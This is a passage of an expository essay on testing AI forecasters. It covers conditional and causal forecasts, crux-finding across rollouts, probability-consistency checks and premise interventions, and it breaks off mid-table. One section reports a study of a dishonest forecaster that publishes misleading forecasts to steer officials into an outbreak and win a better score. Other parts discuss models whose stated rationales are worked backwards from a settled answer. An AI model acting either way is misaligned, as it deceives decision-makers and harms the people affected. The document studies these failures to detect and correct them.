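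There is little evidence that decision forecasts work. FutureSearch judges from the reasoning it has seen that they do as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but it reports no controlled test. Its published track record supports the underlying forecaster but doesn't show whether the added prompt removes correlations. A funder that awarded some grants by lottery could test this by comparing the outcomes of winners and losers with the forecaster's predictions for each.

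Randomising the decision removes the problem. If a coin toss decides whether a law passes, its passing is no sign of a shock, so the conditional and causal forecasts are equal. But Dynomight points out that people want forecasts so that they can choose well, and now they would have to choose at random. The essay's compromise is to roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the decision-maker refunds all bets and does whatever seems best, perhaps after looking at the market's prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Commenters on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight's later essay, discuss randomising as rarely as 0.1% of the time and raising the stakes a thousandfold to compensate. An AI forecaster will answer without any stakes, but the randomised decisions still provide the clean check on its causal forecasts.

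Forecasters can also predict the result of a randomised trial that someone else is running. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a trial by the research group Active Site that tested whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. An AI model could make the same kind of forecast. The forecasters also thought that if a later trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. That forecast is conditional rather than causal, because the finding would be evidence about the danger but wouldn't cause an outbreak.

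No one will decide at random whether to pause AI training. For elections, Dynomight describes the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let bets stand only if the vote is nearly even, so that chance more or less picks the winner. The same rule could apply to a bill that passes or fails by one vote. But a narrow result can have effects of its own. Dynomight imagines a candidate who disputes close defeats, so that a narrow win for the other side leads to riots. The bets would then make the winner look dangerous, even though a clear win for the same person would have been safe. Another option is to replay a simulated world with one thing changed, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans tests of this kind.

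### How well AI forecasters handle conditional questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI has likely caught up with superforecasters covers questions from prediction platforms and questions generated from data series, but not conditional questions as such. In an earlier version of the benchmark, described in the conference presentation *ForecastBench* (2025), half of the 1,000 questions in each set for language models combined two ordinary questions. A model's forecasts for the joint outcomes imply conditional forecasts, since P(Y|X) is the probability of X and Y together divided by the probability of X. The human forecasters never saw these combinations. The benchmark's team calculated the humans' forecasts for them by assuming that the two events were independent, which means the probability of Y is the same whether or not X happens. The comparison therefore shows little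 about who is better at conditional reasoning. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, listed only the two ordinary types of question.

Alexander reports that the institute tested conditional questions separately and found, about a year before November 2026, that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional was. This account is second-hand and includes no figures, and the models are now old. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought current models were still worse than top superforecasters at such questions and wouldn't guess whether they were better than the average smart person. A new benchmark should make the comparison clearer in a few months.

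The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes conditional forecasts by AI. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of global catastrophes. The models also forecast what the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, will be in six months. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, as averaged by the institute.

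The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes such forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policy interventions shape risk, but conditional forecasts can't show this on their own. A high score would also suggest heavier investment, fiercer competition and perhaps weaker regulation, any of which could raise the risk in other ways. The 1.42 therefore does not estimate the effect of a jump in capabilities alone. The institute has also collected preliminary forecasts conditional on policies, and a reader could easily repeat the mistake from the pause example when interpreting them.

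### When the forecast changes the outcome

So far the forecast has had no effect on events. But suppose the central bank dislikes surprising investors, and its chance of cutting rates is 29% plus half the probability that a well-known forecaster publishes. If the forecaster publishes 70%, the chance becomes 64%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 58%, because 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.58. A complete rationale would then have to include the forecast's influence on the bank.

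Sometimes no correct forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the published chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and one of 50% or less leads to many, so any published forecast will be wrong.

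Forecasting separately for each response solves this. The forecaster can publish a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and 0% with it, and both figures remain correct whatever the officials do. Boeken and colleagues show that this works in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and the response and the outcome have no common cause. It would fail if a frightening forecast also made people stay at home before any official order, unless the forecaster included that reaction. They also mention a simpler approach for epidemics, forecasting over a period too short for new policies to take effect.

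A forecaster may still have a reason to lie. Suppose that cases will certainly surge without distancing, and that distancing lowers the chance to 50%. Officials choose whichever response has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster publishes 100% and 50%, the officials impose distancing, and the forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not cases surge. A dishonest one publishes 99% without distancing and 100% with it. The officials do nothing, cases surge, and the dishonest forecaster gets an almost perfect score of 0.0001. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't generally prevent this, even when correct forecasts exist. One of their solutions is to add a reward that depends on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, so that a forecaster who steers officials into an outbreak receives a smaller reward.

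## Finding the premises on which a forecast turns

A premise record is only useful if it contains the right premises. Suppose someone runs the inflation forecaster thirty times on the June rate cut, and the forecasts average 58% but range from 45% to 70%. When asked beforehand for its key assumptions, the forecaster lists wage growth, house prices and the governor's speeches. All thirty rollouts treat those in much the same way. The high and low forecasts differ over whether April's fall in inflation came from a temporary cut in electricity prices, a premise that wasn't on the list.

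The electricity question is a crux, a factual question on which separate rollouts disagree and whose answer could change the forecast. People who disagree also look for cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. With a language model, the disagreement is between runs of the same program, and finding it takes many runs. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that use less compute find the same questions.

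### Three procedures and what they cost

The simplest procedure is to ask a model for the premises before making the forecast. For a basketball game, Reber and colleagues gave a model scouting reports on both teams and asked it for uncertain facts on which reasonable analysts would take opposite sides. If this worked, a user would know what to find out before running the forecaster.

A user can also run the forecaster once and have a model extract the premises that forecast depends on. One run gave about 12 premises for a basketball game and about six for a question from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

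The procedure that takes the most compute is to run the forecaster many times and show the rollouts to a model two at a time. The model lists the factual questions on which the two rollouts differ. It also compares rollouts that reach the same conclusion, because they may rest on conflicting premises. For example, one rollout may predict that a team will win because of its careful passing, while another predicts careless passing but a win through rebounding. Nine rollouts require 36 comparisons, and 30 require 435.

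At discounted bulk prices, the advance prompts cost about 1.2 cents per game, extraction from one finished rollout cost 0.13 cents, and the 36 comparisons cost 6 to 8 cents. Reber and colleagues didn't measure the cost of the rollouts, which is probably larger when each one searches the web. The comparisons for 15 Metaculus questions cost about $62, or roughly $4 per question. A firm with a loan to refinance could easily afford that, but a service that answers thousands of questions a day would find it expensive.

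Many of the extracted cruxes paraphrase one another, so a program has to group them. Reber and colleagues used a reranker, a model that scores how well two texts match. It took 6.4 hours of GPU time for their main comparison, and they estimate that a language model judge would have needed 86 times as much computation.

After grouping, two rollouts forecasting a basketball game gave about four distinct cruxes and nine gave 28, an average of about 3.4 more for each extra rollout. Five of the nine rollouts found 61% of the 28, and seven found 83%. The count showed no sign of levelling off, so nine rollouts probably miss some cruxes. On Metaculus, the count seemed to level off at about five cruxes by twelve rollouts. But some subsets of the twelve gave more distinct cruxes than the full set, which can happen only because the program regroups the cruxes as more are added. The count of five may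 therefore depend as much on how the program groups cruxes as on the forecaster.

### How the cheaper methods did

The Metaculus questions ranged from elections to whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano forecast each question about thirty times, searching the web separately each time. For the 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament, GPT-5.4 nano made nine forecasts per game from fixed scouting reports. Each team had three reports, and each forecast used one report per team. The model made all its forecasts before the outcomes were known.

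Reber and colleagues compared two lists by taking up to 25 cruxes from each and sorting them together into clusters. In the main analysis, two cruxes count as the same if settling one would settle the other. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists.

The overlap is hard to interpret on its own, because a crux that resembles no other sits in a cluster by itself and can't count as shared. The baseline therefore keeps the clusters and shuffles the labels that show which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a cluster of two would get both labels 51% of the time, and a cluster of four 89% of the time. Averaging over all the clusters gives the overlap expected if the pooled cruxes were split into two lists at random.

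The advance lists' overlap with the many-rollout lists was far below the baseline. In the basketball games, the overlap was 13.4%, against a baseline of 39.2%, and it was below the baseline in 55 of 59 games. On Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, against a baseline of 70.9%, and it was below the baseline on 13 of 15 questions.

Scoring a single rollout fairly takes an adjustment, since that rollout also helped to produce the many-rollout list. Reber and colleagues removed every crux that came from a pair containing it and scored both cheap methods against what was left:

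| Method | Basketball overlap | Basketball baseline | Metaculus overlap | Metaculus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking in advance | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| One rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

On Metaculus, the cruxes from one rollout looked like a random sample of the full list from many rollouts. In basketball, they matched 28.6% of the full list, while a random sample of the same size would have matched 37.8%.

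The basketball result for advance lists also held for three models with downloadable weights. The overlap was 38% against a baseline of 52% for Qwen3 32B, 14% against 30% for Gemma 4 31B, and 12% against 19% for gpt-oss 120B. The models wrote different numbers of cruxes, so these gaps can't be used to rank them. In a further test with two models, each predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than it predicted those of the other model's forecasts, so a model seems to have almost no advantage in predicting where its own rollouts will split.

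Extracting premises from each rollout separately and pooling the lists is cheaper than comparing rollouts in pairs. For nine rollouts, it costs about 1.2 cents instead of 6 to 8. When Reber and colleagues tried this on basketball rollouts, the overlap with the pairwise cruxes was 28.2%, close to the baseline of 30.8%. However, the pairwise method also records which rollouts took which side.

### What the mismatch doesn't show

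In the Metaculus test, the model that named cruxes in advance was given only the text of the question. For Frontier, the rollouts differed over the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and over Frontier's score of 0.38 on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk, both of which they had found through web searches. A model without search results could have named them only from its training data, so part of the Metaculus gap comes from missing news rather than poor self-knowledge.

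In the basketball test the predicting model read all the reports, which removes that objection, but two rollouts could still disagree simply because only one had read a report that mentioned a particular fact. One crux for Iowa State against Kentucky was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Anyone can look that up, and the answer might hardly change the forecast. The advance list for the same game included whether free throws would become "a decisive factor", which is too vague to be much use either. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific cruxes, the gap shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points. But the overlap stayed at about 17% and only the baseline fell, so vagueness doesn't explain the whole mismatch.

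The comparison also weights every crux equally, so a forecaster that finds the one disagreement that matters but misses ten trivial ones gets a poor score.

A more basic difficulty is that a premise can strongly affect a forecast without being a crux. Suppose all thirty rollouts give a 60% chance to premise A from the central bank's record, that May inflation comes in below 3%, and all would move their forecasts to 80% or 25% depending on the figure. The rollouts don't disagree about A, so the overlap score would count it as a miss if a forecaster named it in advance, even though it makes a 55-point difference to the forecast. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models can't foresee where their rollouts will disagree, but much weaker evidence about whether they can name what would change their forecasts.

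### Cruxes that move a market

*CruxBench* comes closer to that second question, because it scores a crux by how a market price changes when the answer arrives. Dai and colleagues built it from 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, they gave eight models the same news articles, up to ten, and asked each model for one yes-or-no question that would be settled within a window of at most 30 days. The score compares the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer with the average in the 24 hours after.

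The unit is the bit. If a probability moves from p to q, the score is

q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a market on the rate-cut question agreed with the forecaster. A low inflation figure would move the price from 58% to 80%, which scores 0.80 × log₂(0.80/0.58) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.42) = 0.157 bits. A high figure would move it to 25%, which scores 0.324 bits. The low figure has a 60% chance and the high figure a 40% chance, so the expected score is 0.224 bits, which is the value of learning whether A holds.

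The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, about the score for a move from 50% to 57%. Randomly chosen moments in the window averaged 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. The market moved by 2.7 points around Claude's cruxes and by 1.9 points at random times. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, but the other five models did not. Picking the best moment in each window with hindsight gave 0.129 bits, though nobody could have foreseen all of those moments.

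Some of these low scores come from deadlines or wording rather than bad judgement about what matters. About 64% of the cruxes resolved to no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline, which usually barely moves prices. Wording can also change a score a great deal. For a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of 2025, two models proposed cruxes about nearly the same event. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The arrests lifted the price from 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

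The method can also give credit by accident, because any other news in the same two days affects the price. A second test in *CruxBench* partly addresses this problem. When three smaller models forecast the original questions, giving them the answer to Claude's crux improved their average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Models can therefore name some useful questions in advance, but a user shouldn't expect the list to include the most important one.

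### Premises that every rollout shares

Comparing rollouts also misses some mistakes, because a mistake that all of them make produces no disagreement. Reber and colleagues print a Frontier rollout that shows how serious such a mistake can be. On 1 March 2026, the model was estimating the chance that Frontier would file for bankruptcy before 1 May. Its evidence included the claim that Frontier had not filed by 1 May, which nobody could have known for another two months.

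One step of that rollout starts at 46% and adjusts the odds for nine pieces of evidence, ending at 8%. Two of the nine are versions of this impossible fact. Without them, the same arithmetic gives 83%, which isn't a sensible forecast either, because several of the other seven repeat the same signs of financial trouble. But the low figure depends almost entirely on a premise that required information unavailable to the model. If all thirty rollouts had included that premise, comparing them would not have revealed it.

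A user can look for shared premises, which the pairwise method discards, by extracting the premises of each rollout separately and reading the ones that appear on every list. This takes little extra work, but it will miss an assumption so ingrained in the model that it appears in neither the rollouts nor the extracted lists.

Another option is to ask a different model, which may not make the same assumption, but leading models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone produces errors in the same direction, but 0.77 is far above the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)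 found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), separate models giving trading signals shared a bias towards optimism.

The second model should therefore be one whose past errors differ from the first's, even if it is slightly less accurate. Agreement between two models that usually err together is only weak evidence that a premise is true. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4 contributed disproportionately to combined forecasts because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models. The paper aimed to improve accuracy, but choosing models this way should also help expose shared premises.

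A user can also ask which premises would make the forecast fail if they were false. In the last step of the CIA's key assumptions check, analysts keep only the premises that must be true for their conclusion to hold. The agency gives the example of the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper, in which such a check might have stopped investigators from narrowing their profile of the suspect too early.

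In one of their advance prompts, Reber and colleagues told the model to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong and to work backwards to the reason. In a similar prompt, they asked which of the premises supporting the favourite could fail. They pooled the results for these two prompts with those for the others, so the results don't show whether either is better. The overlap score also couldn't have measured the main benefit of these two prompts, because it gives no credit for finding a premise that every rollout shares.

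In the central bank example, the user might ask, "Inflation came in at 2.8% and the bank still didn't cut rates. Why?" A likely answer is that the bank no longer responds to inflation. All thirty rollouts had taken for granted the structural premise that it does.

A model's answer about what would change its forecast is only a suggestion, because models are often wrong about what would change their own output. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to rewrite an arithmetic problem so that the answer became 25, but the correct answer to its new version was 22. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends giving the model the altered case in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence it.

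The user could start two fresh rollouts, tell both that inflation was 2.8%, and tell only the second that the bank has stopped responding to inflation. If the premise record is accurate, the first should forecast 80% and the second 58%.

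## Checking that the stated probabilities agree

The cheapest test of a premise record uses only the forecaster's own numbers. For the June rate cut, the user asks four questions in four separate calls, so that no answer can influence another. How likely is a cut? How likely is premise A, that May inflation comes in below 3%? How likely is a cut if A holds, and how likely if it fails? By the law of total probability, the first answer has to equal a weighted average of the last two:

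P(cut) = P(A) × P(cut | A) + P(not A) × P(cut | not A)

Suppose the forecaster repeats the record's 0.60, 0.80 and 0.25, which imply 0.58. But when the user asks directly, it gives 0.70.

### How big the gap is and what could cause it

The two figures are 12 percentage points apart. Percentage points are a poor measure near 0 and 1, where a move from 1% to 2% doubles a risk. Researchers therefore often compare log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)):

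ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.847 − 0.323 ≈ 0.52

On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

The gap doesn't show which answer is wrong. The direct 0.70 would fit if the probability of A were 0.82, if a cut were certain whenever A held, or if the chance of a cut without A were 0.55. The difference matters to the firm with a loan to refinance, because if the 0.25 should be 0.55, a high inflation figure threatens its plans much less than the record suggests.

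The gap could also be due to chance. The thirty earlier rollouts on this question ranged from 45% to 70%, so a single answer of 70% may be an unusually high draw, and a forecaster that searches the web may read different articles in each call. The user can address both problems by supplying the same articles every time and repeating each question. If the gap remains, the forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent.

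### Seven models on the same questions

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran this check on seven models that, unlike the one LawZero is developing, had no special training for consistency. Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. In one item, three news sources report on whether an invented textile plant will close, and the premise is that one of them, the Vigoum Gazette, is a careful source. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. Given the sources' track records and current reports, the correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 26%. The plant has an 11% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37% chance if it isn't, for an overall chance of 31%.

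Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to separate persistent inconsistency from noise. If the rate-cut question gave gaps of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, the inconsistency would be persistent. If it gave 0.52, −0.40 and −0.12, the gaps would average zero and the inconsistency would be noise, which a user can reduce by asking several times. Potash estimated the noise from how much the gaps varied between wordings, and the persistent part from how far their average typically was from zero, after correcting for the noise left in an average of three.

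| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent inconsistency | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

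The first three columns of figures are in log-odds. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The figures for persistent inconsistency give extra weight to large gaps, so DeepSeek's is higher than its average gap because it was almost exact on most items and badly off on a few. Potash could distinguish persistent inconsistency from zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap but need different fixes. Averaging several answers should help with GLM but not much with Gemini, because Gemini's contradictions would mostly recur in each answer. Adding a constant to Gemini's forecasts wouldn't fix them either, because its gaps differ in size and direction from question to question.

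A large gap is a useful warning that the direct answer may be far off. Within each model, questions with larger gaps also had larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, as in the rate-cut example, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times what it was when the gap was 0.1 or less. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability are 0.52 apart, at least one must be 0.26 or more from the true value.

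Automatically replacing the 0.70 with 0.58 would be a mistake, though. When the gap was above 0.5, the figure computed from the model's other answers was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

Longer reasoning didn't seem to make the models more consistent. The two most consistent models wrote the least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. Wordings that drew more reasoning did not get more consistent answers. The correlations were between −0.08 and 0.13, and none was distinguishable from zero.

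Almost all of the models' causal forecasts matched the back-door formula when Potash compared them. DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake, on the same question about charging batteries. The question was what the success rate would be if slow charging were imposed on all the batteries. DeepSeek gave 0.67, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its other answers implied the correct figure, 0.605. This is the same kind of mistake as in the pause-law example. However, the comparison covered only five battery questions, and the prompt named the one common cause that mattered, whereas a forecaster in the pause example has to think of the shock without being told.

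### Real questions are less tidy

Potash's items put all the evidence in the prompt and list the possible answers to the hidden question, such as careful or careless. Potash also kept only items whose main probabilities lay between 10% and 90% and whose premises changed the answer by at least about ten points, which would have excluded a law with a 1.5% chance of passing. The models did worst when the prompt used words like "usually" and the answer depended on several linked claims. Gemini's average gap on these items was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. No model's average gap exceeded 0.055 on short calculations with every number stated.

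The gaps are also large on real forecasting questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but they typically missed by about 22 points. When exactly one of three or more outcomes had to happen, the typical miss was about 47 points. A forecaster would miss by that much by giving a 58% chance of a rate cut, 60% of no change and 29% of a rise. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76% for the opposites but only 21% for the larger sets, so noise explains little of the error on the larger sets.

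Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found that small changes to a prompt can also make a model less consistent. They asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a share's return the next day falling in a certain range. The probabilities conflicted more when the prompt included a news headline about the company, or even a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Repeating the questions wouldn't have helped much, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. But the conflicts almost disappeared when all 14 events were in a single prompt. A user who asks for the whole premise record in one call may therefore get probabilities that agree with one another but don't match the forecaster's answer to a separate question about a rate cut.

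### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

Inconsistency can also be measured in money. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to test AI models. By this theorem, a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when nobody can combine bets at those odds to guarantee a profit. The test needs no outcomes, so it works for questions that won't resolve for decades.

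Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks on this idea, including one for the law of total probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.70 and 0.40 to two wordings of the same question. A trader treats these as prices in two markets and moves both to 0.555. Under the rules of the markets, moving a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1−q)/(1−p)) if it doesn't. The total profit is:

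If it happens: ln(0.555/0.70) + ln(0.555/0.40) = 0.095

If it doesn't: ln(0.445/0.30) + ln(0.445/0.60) = 0.095

The trader gains 0.095 either way, and no other price guarantees a larger profit. Paleka and colleagues count a guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster gives the trader roughly that much by assigning 50% to one party winning an election and 60% to its only rival. If the 0.70 and 0.58 for the rate cut were answers to two wordings of one question, the guaranteed profit would be 0.016, which would count as a modest failure.

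The early reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on opposites for 58% of pairs drawn from forecasting platforms, and the check on total probability for 47% of sets. Newer models probably do better, but how these failures relate to accuracy is still informative. Across the forecasters in the study, the check that correlated most strongly with the Brier score was whether P(A) × P(B | A) matched the forecast for A and B together. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the law of total probability, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11, though a second, statistical measure of the same failures gave 0.77 and 0.06.

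This doesn't contradict Potash's result, because Potash compared questions within one model, while Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters. The four-question check is therefore a reasonable way to decide which of a forecaster's answers to distrust, but a poor way to choose between forecasters. A broader set of checks may work better for that. Across 15 models, Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between inconsistency on their 14 events and the Brier score, though some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

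Making a forecaster consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to the prices the trader would choose. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment but were not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one for total probability.

### Predictable changes of mind

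The law of total probability also requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it might give later, weighted by how likely it is to give each one. Statisticians call this the martingale property. On 9 June, the inflation forecaster gives 58%. It expects to move to 80% the next day with probability 0.60 and to 25% with probability 0.40, which averages to 58%. If it expected an average of 65% the next day, it should already give 65%.

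He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether models' changes of mind while reasoning can be predicted from their starting view. They fitted a straight line:

change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

The Martingale Score, M, should be zero. If it is positive, models that start with a high probability tend to raise it, and those that start with a low one tend to lower it or raise it less. The study covered six models, three system prompts and three subjects: forecasting, disputes about values, and decisions on academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputes about values. The forecasting average means that at each step, a model starting at 80% moved up about two points more than one starting at 30%. On forecasting questions, setups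 with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores.

He and colleagues interpret a positive score as entrenchment, the habit of reasoning towards what one already believes. That would be a problem for rationales, because the model would be choosing reasons to fit its forecast instead of basing the forecast on them. But a model that starts too close to 50% and then corrects itself would also get a positive score, even though its reasoning improved the forecast.

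The beliefs are also somewhat doubtful, because GPT-4o assigned them. It read each chain of thought and gave a probability after every step, and its instructions asked for its own view as an independent observer. The score may therefore partly measure how the text affects a reader. GPT-4o's ratings did correlate well with two people's, at 0.88 and 0.72, on about twenty questions each. A forecaster that records its own probability at every step, as Murphy's does, would remove the need for a judge. It would also allow a test with outside news, which He and colleagues left for later work.

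### Why matching numbers aren't enough

If the gap between 0.70 and 0.58 persists when every call has the same evidence, at least one of the four stated probabilities is not the one the forecaster is using. The user can therefore tell that the record contains an error before the inflation figure comes out.

A match shows much less, because a forecaster can easily produce one after the fact. If it has already settled on 0.58 for a cut, it can write down 0.60 for A and 0.80 for a cut if A holds, then solve for the probability of a cut if A does not hold: (0.58 − 0.60 × 0.80) / 0.40 = 0.25. Asking for the probabilities in separate calls makes this harder, but a model can still settle on an overall forecast in its chain of thought and work backwards from it.

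*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* shows that making forecasts consistent does not always make them more accurate. When GPT-5.1 was told to reconcile its own conflicting forecasts, it removed every violation, but its Brier score got 4% worse. A smaller model trained for both accuracy and consistency improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given the reasoning behind each forecast and by 2.7% when given only the numbers. A user who finds a mismatch should therefore read the reasons for the conflicting answers before changing any of them.

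Irrelevant premises pass the check automatically. Suppose the premise is that it will rain in the capital on 18 June, with a probability of 0.30, and the forecaster gives a 58% chance of a cut whether or not it rains. The sum is 0.30 × 0.58 + 0.70 × 0.58 = 0.58, which matches the 58% forecast.

A forecaster can state a large swing for a premise that doesn't affect its forecast. The jobs forecaster ignores inflation, but it has read many articles about central banks, so it could give the same four probabilities for premise A as the inflation forecaster. Those probabilities would agree with each other, but if inflation then came in at 3.2%, the jobs forecaster would still forecast 58%.

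## Testing whether a stated premise moves the forecast

A forecaster can give consistent answers about a premise it ignores, so the next test changes what the forecaster reads. Suppose the inflation forecaster works from ten articles about the June decision. One reports that most analysts expect May inflation of 2.8%. This is the main evidence for premise A, that May inflation will be below 3%. The user deletes that article without telling the forecaster, then asks in separate calls how likely A is and how likely a rate cut is.

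Say the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.30. If the premise record is accurate, the chance of a cut should now be:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.415

Multiplying the change in A's probability by the stated swing gives the same result: −0.30 × 0.55 = −0.165. The record therefore implies a fall of 16.5 points, from 58% to 41.5%.

If the forecast falls only to 56%, A has little effect on it. A 2-point fall for a 30-point change in A's probability implies that the forecast would differ by about 7 points, not 55, between A being true and A being false. A firm that planned to wait for the inflation figure before refinancing would learn that the figure will hardly change this forecast.

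If A's probability stays at 0.60, the user has learned nothing about A and needs to change some other evidence for it. The user should also compare forecasts from before any final correction, such as Platt scaling. Platt scaling with a constant of √3 would turn a fall from 58% to 41.5% into one from 64% to 36%, making an accurate record look wrong.

### Telling a shift from noise

The thirty earlier rollouts on the June question ranged from 45% to 70%, which suggests a standard deviation of about six points. If the user runs the forecaster once with the article and once without it, the difference has a standard error of 8.5 points. A 2-point fall could mean that A has no effect, or that it has the full 16.5-point effect and random variation offset most of it. With ten runs on each side, the standard error is 2.7 points, so a 2-point fall is still indistinguishable from zero but clearly smaller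 than 16.5.

Real forecasters can be noisy too. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) ran a forecaster built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same 500 questions. The two forecasts differed by 6 points on average, although each was already the median of five samples. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) asked four newer models whether cancer drug trials would run to completion, and one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. With forecasts like these, a small influence either disappears or appears as a complete reversal, so the implied shift is hard to test. Alur and colleagues warn that ignoring variation between runs may undermine the results of forecasting studies in general.

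Removing an article also shortens the prompt, which can itself change the forecast. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles to each question, forecasts rose by an average of 3.6 points in one version of their forecaster and 7 points in another. A better comparison replaces the inflation article with a neutral one of similar length and keeps the other nine the same. The forecaster should not be able to search during the test, because it might find the analysts' 2.8% on another website.

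### Three ways to change a premise

The user could tell the forecaster that May inflation came in at 3.2%. This checks the record's conditional forecast of 25%, but it doesn't show whether A influenced today's 58%. A forecaster that copied the 58% from a betting market can still give a sensible answer to a hypothetical question.

Removing the article tests whether the evidence for A affects today's forecast. The forecaster isn't told which premise the user is interested in, so it can't easily tailor its forecast to the expected answer.

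A user with enough access to the model can also edit its chain of thought to test whether the written reasoning affects the forecast. For example, the user could stop the model after it writes that inflation will probably be below 3%, change "probably" to a 30% chance, and let the model continue.

The results can differ. Here are four invented forecasters that all give a 58% chance of a cut and have identical premise records:

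| | Reasons in writing | Decides while reading | Copies a market price | Looks only at jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
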